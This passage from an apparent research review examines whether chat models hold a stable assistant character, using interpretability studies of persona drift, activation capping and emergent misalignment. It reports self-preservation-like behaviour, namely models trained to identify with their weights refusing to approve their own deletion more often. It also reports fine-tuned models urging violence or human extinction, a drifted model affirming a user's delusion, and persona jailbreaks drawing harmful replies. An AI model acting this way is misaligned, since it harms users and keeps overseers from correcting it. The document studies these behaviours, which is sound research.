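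Even when the model plays a dragon, its judgement seems to depend on how the assistant would have read the text, which fits the idea of a core better than a set of equal characters. G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses, that its current character wrote the text or that the assistant did, but calls this account speculative. Part of the argument is that each character's vector is a departure from the assistant's. This is weak evidence on its own, because researchers can choose any point as the origin and describe the other characters as departures from it. The evidence is also correlational, and predictions for evaluators left out of the fit had a correlation of only 0.47 with the actual claims.

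Entropy is an awkward measure of consolidation because it is closely related to the variety of a model's replies. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared five chat models and found that each had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's replies to the same questions. When they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write and read as different characters, entropy was lower when the writer and reader matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. But a model whose sampling has narrowed, like Model B in the earlier example, would also have low entropy on its usual replies, so this result cannot count as evidence of consolidation under a criterion that excludes output variety.

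### A character or a position in the chat format

The features that the assistant shares with other roles might only indicate that the model's turn has begun, and have nothing to do with character. A chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns, labels the model's turn the same way whether the model answers as itself or as Jamy. Danilov and colleagues took many of their features from the template's tokens, which makes this explanation more credible.

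Chat training does produce features tied to the template. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models together. The features specific to the chat model included ones related to template tokens, personal questions, false information and refusals.

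The model writes both stories and role-play in its own turn, but the shared features almost never fire in stories, so they cannot simply mark that turn. They might instead mark turns in which the model replies to someone who has spoken to it, which fits better. This would explain the features for comforting the user and asking for questions, since Jamy does both. It explains less well the layer-9 feature for identifying as an AI, which fires in 74 percent of Jamy's samples even though a janitor's reply gives no reason for it.

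Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied the effect of the turn separately in October 2026. They placed the same neutral text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the activations. Since the text never changed, any difference came from the label on the message and its formatting. They computed the ratio

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

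where D is the distance between the activations for two versions. If the user and system versions were 2 apart and the assistant version were 5 from each, R would be 0.4. The model carries a mark on its own turn if the assistant version stands apart in this way in at least 80 percent of 75 test texts, at some layer beyond the first third of the network.

Thirteen of 25 models had the mark. Only seven models could identify their own messages, and all seven had the mark. To test whether the models used it, Li and colleagues edited eight directions per layer in six models. Replacing the assistant version's values with the user version's reduced how often the models identified their own messages as theirs to 7 percent or less. The reverse edit made them attribute user messages to themselves more often, although the size of the effect varied greatly. In a guessing game, the edits could also change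 whether a model acted as the guesser or as the player with the secret number, even though no one asked it who had written which message. After the edits, the models still answered at least 93 percent of arithmetic and reading questions correctly.

A mark of this kind is causally important but carries little information about character. It attaches to neutral text, whether or not the model wrote it, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the edits affected honesty or helpfulness. It can also depend on small formatting details. In the mode without written reasoning, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B claimed its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when the researchers removed an empty reasoning block that the template adds to the assistant's messages.

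The other 12 models, all trained for chat, lacked the mark, so a model does not seem to need it to have an assistant role. However, the study did not include Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, so it can't rule out the format explanation for the features in those models. The newer Gemma-4-31B had no mark when the labelled message opened the conversation, but had one just before its reply when the message followed a user's request. Editing the mark in Danilov and colleagues' models and checking whether Jamy still comforted the user would distinguish between the two explanations.

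Results from OLMo-3 32B suggest that the link to the format can weaken during training. G. and Lindsey found that after supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only in assistant turns. After preference tuning, the difference also appeared in user turns and in text without a template, and reinforcement learning widened it. A turn marker cannot explain this broader difference, but a model can recognise its own writing without having a settled set of values.

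Format has a clearer effect on what models say about themselves. In *As a Language Model* (September 2026), Maczan asked eight chat models with up to 9 billion parameters questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?", with and without the chat template. With the template, 53 percent of replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1 percent described feelings or other experiences. Without it, 36 percent contained a disclaimer and 15 percent described experiences. The base versions gave disclaimers in 12 percent of replies.

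The rate of disclaimers rose 41 points from base model to chat model, with 24 points appearing without the chat template and 17 depending on it. Training therefore changed how the models describe themselves even outside the chat format. In three models, Maczan added a direction for disclaimers to the activations without the template, and the rate rose to at least the level seen with it. In Gemma 2 9B, it went from 52 to 75 percent, the same as with the template. A random direction had little effect in two of the models but lowered the rate by 25 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the control was not clean there. These results make a model's statements about being an AI poor evidence of a settled character, although such a character could also change its manner with the setting.

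A mark on the model's turn also does not determine what its "I" refers to, which training can change fairly easily. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that described the self in one way, without stating any preferences or values. Before this training, the models called an identical copy running elsewhere "me" in fewer than 1 percent of responses. This rose to 70 percent after training that identified the self with the model's weights, but was 0 percent after training that identified it with a single running process. The change also affected decisions about the model's own future, as the weights version refused to approve deleting its parameters more often, by 45 percentage points. The experiment did not test whether the rest of the assistant's character changes along with what "I" refers to.

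## Whether the assistant representation stays stable

If training has settled a chat model on one character, the internal representation of that character should be stable across contexts. "Stable" can mean three different things:

- The activations stay in the same place whatever the conversation is about.
- They return to that place after something has pushed them away.
- The direction that researchers use to measure the place keeps its meaning from one conversation to another.

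The assistant representation can shift between topics even if the character is stable, just as an adviser with firm values speaks differently at a funeral than at a budget meeting. Returning after a disturbance is closer to what people mean by a settled character. Researchers can judge the shift or the return only if the direction they measure along keeps the same meaning.

### Drift during conversations

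Persona drift is the movement of a model's activations away from the assistant's usual region during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues measured it by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users who talked to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B about coding, writing, personal problems in a therapy-like setting, and the philosophy of AI. They invented five users with short life stories for each domain, and Kimi K2 supplied 20 topics per user, for 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. They then averaged the activations over each reply and projected them onto the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of the roles a model can play to the default assistant.

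In coding and writing conversations, the models' activations moved slightly but stayed in the assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further toward the other roles. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, though real people might steer a conversation differently.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether user messages could predict where a model's next reply would fall on the axis. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, requests to write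 in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it.

Position on the axis is loosely related to harmful behaviour. The researchers paired 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions to open 2,750 conversations, then followed each opening with harmful requests, such as how to make a ransomware attack succeed. The farther the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful replies. Drift can also lead to harmful replies when the user requests nothing harmful. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant's range, told the user they were not losing touch with reality.

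### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work on one project for hours. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with such agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points they copied the session, told the model in the copy to set the task aside, and asked it a question, such as which programming language it liked best. A judge model scored the reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant). For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

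In the most closely studied session, the real history lowered the score by at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models. After filler, for example, one model replied that it had no preferences, but after the coding session it chose Python. Answers to factual questions, such as 7 times 8, hardly changed. The shift appeared early, after a single step in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by step 25 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and did not build up. Among models tested in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

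The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the gap was 0.165 points according to the main judge but 0.037 according to the consensus of five judges. A model saying that it likes Python is also doubtful evidence that it has lost its character. Replies to questions about the model's identity stayed near the top of the scale in both conditions.

A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models close to the maximum score. Ding and colleagues describe this as restoring the assistant's manner, but the reminder stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge rewarded. The models may therefore have recovered because they follow instructions, rather than because they tend to return to the assistant.

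### Holding the assistant in place

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, keeps a model's activations near the assistant. It replaces each activation h with h + max(0, τ − h · v)v, where v is the axis scaled to length 1, so a projection below the threshold τ rises to τ and a higher one stays the same. The researchers set τ close to the default assistant's average and capped 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. Harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign a persona fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability, and the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed it was awakening. This is good evidence that position along the axis affects behaviour, but capping does not in itself consolidate the character, which would require the assistant's behaviour to persist with the cap switched off. A separate program reapplies the cap at every token,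 and it would work equally well on a model with no tendency to stay near the assistant. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes using the same operation to make a model's reasoning refer to its developer's written specification, which is a topic rather than a character.

### Regions that a model resists leaving

In April 2026, Beckmann and Butlin proposed that some personas are regions of attraction, which a model tends to enter and then stay in, much as a ball rolls into a valley and rolls back after a small push. The ridges between valleys would make personas distinct from one another instead of points on a continuous scale.

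Beckmann and Butlin name three candidates. They are most confident about the assistant. The second is an "evil" persona, which emerges after fine-tuning on quite different kinds of bad examples. They cite researchers who found it hard to steer a model back once a conversation had led it to this persona. The third is "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have found in a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin locate Aura in the part of the axis that Qwen reached in the conversation about its awakening.

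Their argument that the assistant region resists departure is that a model leaves it only under pressure from the conversation. But a model with no resistance at all would also stay near the assistant until the messages changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technical questions draw a model toward position 10 and emotional messages toward position 4, and that a user sends two technical questions followed by two emotional messages. A model that responds only to the latest message goes straight to each position, while a model that resists might cover half the distance each turn:

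| Message | Position without resistance | Position with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 10 |
| Technical | 10 | 10 |
| Emotional | 4 | 7 |
| Emotional | 4 | 5.5 |

Without resistance, the kind of message predicts the position perfectly but not the change, because the same emotional message produces a drop of 6 the first time and no change the second. This matches the regressions, where the latest message predicted position well but movement hardly at all. With resistance, the position also depends on the model's previous position, so the message alone predicts it less accurately.

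The regressions therefore count against strong resistance but do not rule out moderate resistance. Between 23 and 47 percent of the variation in position remains unexplained, and some of that could come from the model's earlier position. Users also tend to stay on one subject, which gives a resistant model time to catch up and makes it look like one that follows the latest message. Adding the previous position to the regression would help distinguish the two.

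One of Lu and colleagues' conversations looks more like a return to the assistant persona. A user told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its activations moved far from the assistant. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the activations gradually moved back. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the samples, although it had answered every earlier unethical request. The researchers interpret this as an "Assistant attractor". However, ordinary questions of this kind move a model toward the assistant anyway. A better test would start the model from many positions, send the same neutral messages each time, and check whether the activations for its replies converged on a few separate positions.

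More direct evidence of attraction exists on a much smaller scale. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated an activation in small steps without changing its length and passed each version through several layers. In some regions, called basins, the outputs bunched together, which means that the layers shrink small disturbances there. Activations from ordinary text lay in these basins and were separated from one another by barriers, where the outputs spread apart. Artificial activations with similar overall statistics generally had no barrier between them.

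In Llama 3 8B Instruct, helpful replies and refusals fell into different basins. When researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the later tokens mostly stayed in that basin. The words already written may partly explain this lasting effect, since a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

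These basins are too common to identify a character. Finlayson and colleagues did not test personas, but they found barriers between activations taken at random from ordinary documents, and separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. The pull they measured also acts across a few layers while the model processes one token, whereas a persona region has to keep the model in character over many turns.

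Whole conversations can also settle into patterns characteristic of a model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The debates started out alike, but each model's debates ended in a distinct region of text-embedding space, even when neither copy had a side to defend. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own region, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn toward its partners'. Because the study compared embeddings of the text, not activations, shared phrases and stylistic habits could account for the regions. Reliably ending in the same region is also a kind of uniform output, which cannot by itself be evidence of consolidation.

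### What carries a persona from one turn to the next

For a persona to last through a conversation, the model must carry information about it from turn to turn. When a model processes a token, each attention head computes a key and a value. The value holds information, and later tokens use the keys to find the values relevant to them. The model stores both in the key-value cache, which *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) compares to a notebook of conclusions that the model has already drawn from the text.

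In one of two small experiments with Qwen 3 32B and the conversation about its awakening, Beckmann and Butlin capped the activations only while the model was writing its own replies. The activations on the replies stayed near the assistant's position, but those on the user's words followed almost the same path along the axis as they did without the cap. They infer that the persona is active only while the model writes, and that the model uses the axis to represent the user during user turns. A simpler explanation is that the position depends largely on the words being processed, since the user's messages came from the same conversation in both runs. On either account, the model does not hold the assistant's position continuously.

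Their other experiment tested whether the cache brings the persona back when the model resumes writing. After Qwen processed the conversation, they shifted the keys and values stored for its own earlier turns by about 15 percent along the axis, at layers 32 to 47, without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. On 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety, the edit lowered a judge model's average rating of the answers from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully Aura).

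An edit that left the words untouched changed the answers, so the model must rebuild its persona partly from stored activations. The results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. The article gives no result for an equally large edit in a random direction, which might also have disrupted the Aura persona.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, found a similar effect with a different pair of characters. They told Llama 3.1 8B to play Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse, and asked it why a sourdough starter had died. As it answered, they replaced part of its K/V cache with the cache from a run where it played Priya, an anxious coding student. Replacing layers 9 to 20 made the reply sound like Priya, with expressions like "um" and "oh no". Replacing layers 1 to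 8 did not, and replacing layers 21 to 31 brought in some of Priya's expressions but made the text very repetitive.

Priya's cache also contained the words she had already written, and those alone might have changed the reply. So the researchers repeated the experiment with identical words in both runs, changing only the instructions. When they replaced the middle layers, the model's internal state still shifted 3.60 units toward Priya, compared with 3.83 before. A persona can therefore affect the cache through more than its choice of words, at least for these two characters, who were chosen because they were unusually far apart.

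Sun and colleagues also pushed the activations toward a target persona at a single late layer and measured the model's own movement at the next token. It was about as large as the push and almost opposite in direction. The architecture would produce this result in any model, even though it resembles the resistance that Beckmann and Butlin describe. A push after layer 28 can change the stored keys and values only in later layers, and the next token's activation at layer 28 does not depend on those. The earlier push can therefore affect that activation only by changing which word the model wrote.

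A persona's persistence through the cache is also weak evidence of what training has made stable. The cache preserves whichever persona has been speaking, so it sustained Aura just as it would sustain the assistant. A new conversation starts without that cache, so the model's return to the assistant must come from its weights and the chat format.

### Directions that change their meaning

All these measurements rest on the assumption that a direction means the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the beginning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for factuality. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each of the two answers filled in, and trained a probe on the activations at the answer to tell true answers from false ones. They measured how well the probe separated the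 two with

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions q. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the probe now takes the false answer for the true one.

Their first probe's output reversed as soon as a user declared opposite day and asked for wrong answers, so the probe had probably learned which answer the model was expected to give. The researchers trained a more robust probe by including opposite-day examples. They then had the model process two prewritten conversations, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it praised the power of chakras (spiritual energy centres) and eventually called itself a god.

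After both conversations, the new probe still separated true answers from false ones on basic science questions, but its classifications reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78 percent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general factual questions.

The reversals seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes had a much weaker effect. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly restored the margin.

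The direction may represent what the current speaker would treat as true, in which case the speaker has changed but the direction's meaning has not. Alternatively, the direction may have come to represent something else for some topics. The results for science questions rule out a general reversal but fit both explanations. Lampinen and colleagues favour the first, which they describe as role-play, but they tested only a few conversations.

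Steering can become unreliable in the same way. The researchers found a separate direction, just before the answer, and steering along it made the model say "yes" more often when no conversation came first. The same steering pushed the model's answers toward "no" after the chakra conversation, but had roughly its usual effect after the conversation about consciousness.

The Assistant Axis could have this problem too, because Lu and colleagues computed it from replies to single questions and then applied it to long, intimate conversations. A falling projection might mean that the model had moved away from the assistant persona, or that emotional language had lowered the projection while the persona stayed the same.

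The capping experiments suggest that the movement was real, because raising the projection in those conversations made the replies more like the assistant's, so the axis still had its expected effect. *ContextEcho* reports evidence against this. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along the axis after a coding session, its position recovered but its judged behaviour did not. However, they intervened at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping worked only when applied to several layers at once.

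A direct check would be to recompute the axis midway through a therapy-like conversation, by asking the original 240 questions there with and without role prompts. If the new axis had a cosine similarity near 1 with the old one, the drift would more likely be real movement. A much lower value would suggest that the measure had shifted.

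## How one character representation affects many behaviours

The best-studied example of one character representation affecting many behaviours comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. If the bad behaviour spreads because the model's character has shifted, then its representation of character must broadly influence its behaviour.

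### From bad advice to bad behaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an insecure answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Most of its answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

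Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model misaligned, but correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

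The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of refusals doesn't fully explain it. It also appeared when the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that training draws on a representation of misbehaviour that the model already has. Some of these models referred to playing a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

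### The toxic persona feature

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers compared its activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle-layer activations for a sample of its pre-training text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
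3. They took 1,000 of the features that had risen and added each one to the original model's activations, to see which of them produced misalignment. They limited the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.
4. They tested whether subtracting the most effective features made the fine-tuned models behave better, and read the texts that activated these features most.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Changes in its activation separated every misaligned model in their main comparison from every aligned one. Its activation also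 rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests.

Their explanation, which is close to the persona selection model's, is that the bad examples strengthen a nasty persona from pre-training, which also brings out that persona's other habits.

The feature does not control every kind of bad behaviour, however. Adding it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to more factual errors. Several of the other ten features also concern sarcasm. These were more active in models trained on obviously wrong answers, and those models gave more absurd replies. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control. GPT-4o seems to have drawn on a group of related characters, in proportions that depended on the training data.

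### Single features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same field. For each feature they computed

shift = average activation in the harmful copy − average activation in the benign copy

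In a made-up example, a feature for medical terms averages 0.9 in both copies, while a feature for mockery averages 0.1 in the benign copy and 0.6 in the harmful one. The shifts are 0 and 0.5, so comparing the copies reveals the mockery but not what the model learned about medicine.

Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection to alignment, so the researchers chose 126 by reading their descriptions. Of these, 25 produced misalignment when added alone. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. The strongest features in the other three models did so 16 to 35 percent of the time.

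Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never had this effect. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, their best rates averaged no more than 0.2 percent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features. The 62 percent figure still warrants caution because it came from strong steering, and Gemma's outputs sometimes included a note that the cruel plans were hypothetical. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1 percent, but subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it.

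To look for the kind of text that might have taught the models these features, the researchers also ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. Because the models' training data are not public, this ranking shows what the features respond to but not where the features came from.

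Fine-tuning on the documents mostly made the models incoherent, even after the researchers reformatted the documents as questions and answers. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 percent, and in that case 32 percent of answers were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Gemma 3 fine-tuned on these reached a misalignment rate of 10.4 percent, with under 10 percent of answers incoherent. The same procedure with random documents gave a misalignment rate of 4.0 percent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that this requires examples that look like an assistant's answers.

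### One shift or many separate lessons

When fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's other behaviour, the cause might have nothing to do with character. Nadaf describes an account called accumulation, in which fine-tuning changes whatever helps with the task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. In the rival account, inference, the training examples shift a representation of the speaker that the model uses everywhere, as in the persona selection model.

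To test the two accounts, Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in each of four fields. The four sets of directions overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would.

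Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. After normal fine-tuning, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the directions during fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. These results are evidence against the model learning many separate lessons, because blocking a few directions chosen in advance should not have stopped all of them.

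But the same intervention stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad adviser at all. Another of Nadaf's results goes against the inference account. Insecure code presented as teaching material should be poor evidence of malice, yet models trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for models trained on ordinary insecure code. These results all come from one model.

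In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the character in the training data directly. A latent variable is a hidden quantity that explains why many observed ones change together. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and cars as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. The fine-tuned models also showed each trait in fields outside the training data. Training on the evil answers caused much more misalignment than training on wrong advice, which caused almost none. It also left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the misalignment.

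The evil answers were openly malicious, so they differed from the wrong advice in content as well as character, which weakens this comparison. Su and colleagues also found that examples that pushed activations further along a persona vector for evil led to more evil behaviour, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

### Why it is not a single switch

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that whether a fine-tuned model acts evil depends on the prompt. They took 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If fine-tuning had switched the model to an evil character, that character should have appeared whatever the user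 asked. Distance did make no difference when the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character. They used the best layer for each combination and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts.

Training examples written as code produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. So no single direction captures the misalignment from all training data. A shift in character could still explain the results if the new character is stronger in situations that resemble its training.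 This would also explain why the advice datasets have similar directions.

Domingues and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying behaviour. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored them on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, and the researchers consider the reason an open question.

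Harmful training may affect many behaviours partly because it damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, as Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme answers 73 percent of the time, up from 19 percent. The models also became less consistent when answering the same question as the same persona. When not playing a role, most still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models did not when told to play toxic characters. This is evidence against a simple swap of one character for another. Training on secure code also increased extreme answers, to 48 percent, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general.

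A shift in character is still the better explanation for why so many behaviours change, mainly because one feature or a few directions can produce or prevent so much of the change. But the shift can involve several characters, and its strength varies with context.

### Does this apply to the assistant?

A critic could object that none of this concerns the assistant's own representation. A feature for villains might affect many behaviours because villains do many bad things, while the assistant's good behaviour depends on many separate habits.

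Vetter and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmful medical advice, which weakened some of its features. Strengthening one of these, a feature for claims about the assistant's role, cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. A feature connected with the assistant's identity can therefore affect behaviour well beyond statements about identity. Lu and colleagues similarly found that holding a model near the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis reduces harmful replies.

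This reply is only partial. In Gemma 2, a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty worked just as well, reducing misalignment from 27.5 to 1.3 percent, so any push toward careful language might help. Nadaf's experiment also gives the critic some support. The directions for reckless and cautious speakers had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the model's assistant direction. After Nadaf took out this overlap, removing what remained still prevented all misalignment, so at least part of what makes the model misbehave is separate from the assistant direction.

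A more direct test would be to weaken the assistant's identity features in an ordinary chat model. If the model then hid more mistakes, flattered users more and took less care with their secrets, the assistant's representation would affect many behaviours, as the villain's seems to. Danilov and colleagues found that removing one assistant feature at a time rarely changed much, so the test would probably need to weaken several at once.

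### Learning from stories about people

Fine-tuning can also change the assistant when the training data contains no examples of an assistant behaving badly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the training stories were harmless, the rate with insulting users was 0.9 percent.

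Some of the 16 percent may be cases where the model gave in to an angry user. In a stricter test, the insult had nothing to do with the advice and the user showed no preference between a safe and an unsafe option. The 100 stories had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 in this test, but with 2,000 such stories in its training data, it recommended the unsafe option between 8 and 64 percent of the time, depending on the scenario.

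The assistant also picked up a preference that no character stated. In one set of stories, an adviser gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the adviser's body language suggested a dislike of them. After these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support 16 percent of the time. After stories in which the adviser seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, it chose the spreadsheet task 66 percent of the time. Its preference for logic puzzles also increased, although the stories never mentioned them.

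The assistant was more likely to copy characters that resembled it. In one experiment, a helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something, while a dismissive character talked about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped. The assistant copied the helpful character in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive one in about 10 percent. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it copied the dismissive character more. The model seems to represent the assistant as similar enough to helpful people that what it learns about them carries over to the assistant.

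The same results are hard to explain with the persona selection model. Stories about other people are not direct evidence about the assistant's character, and pre-training is unlikely to have produced a persona who is helpful but talks about bees when told not to do something. The researchers suggest that the language model learns to link a behaviour to an internal state, such as that of a helpful speaker who has just been insulted, and repeats the behaviour when the assistant is in a similar state. The assistant still identified as an AI and was otherwise helpful, so a character can acquire an odd habit without becoming a different character.

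The effect may be smaller in real training, where such stories would be a tiny part of the data. A base model trained on a mixture more like pre-training data copied the characters much less. However, simple triggered behaviours persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data.

### Central but easy to move

A little training can change the character a model displays. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment by retraining the model on about 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the model still wrote more insecure code than it did after retraining on secure code.

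A better starting character doesn't seem to protect a model much against harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data differed in its content about AI. The model with extra text about well-behaved AI was substantially less misaligned at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

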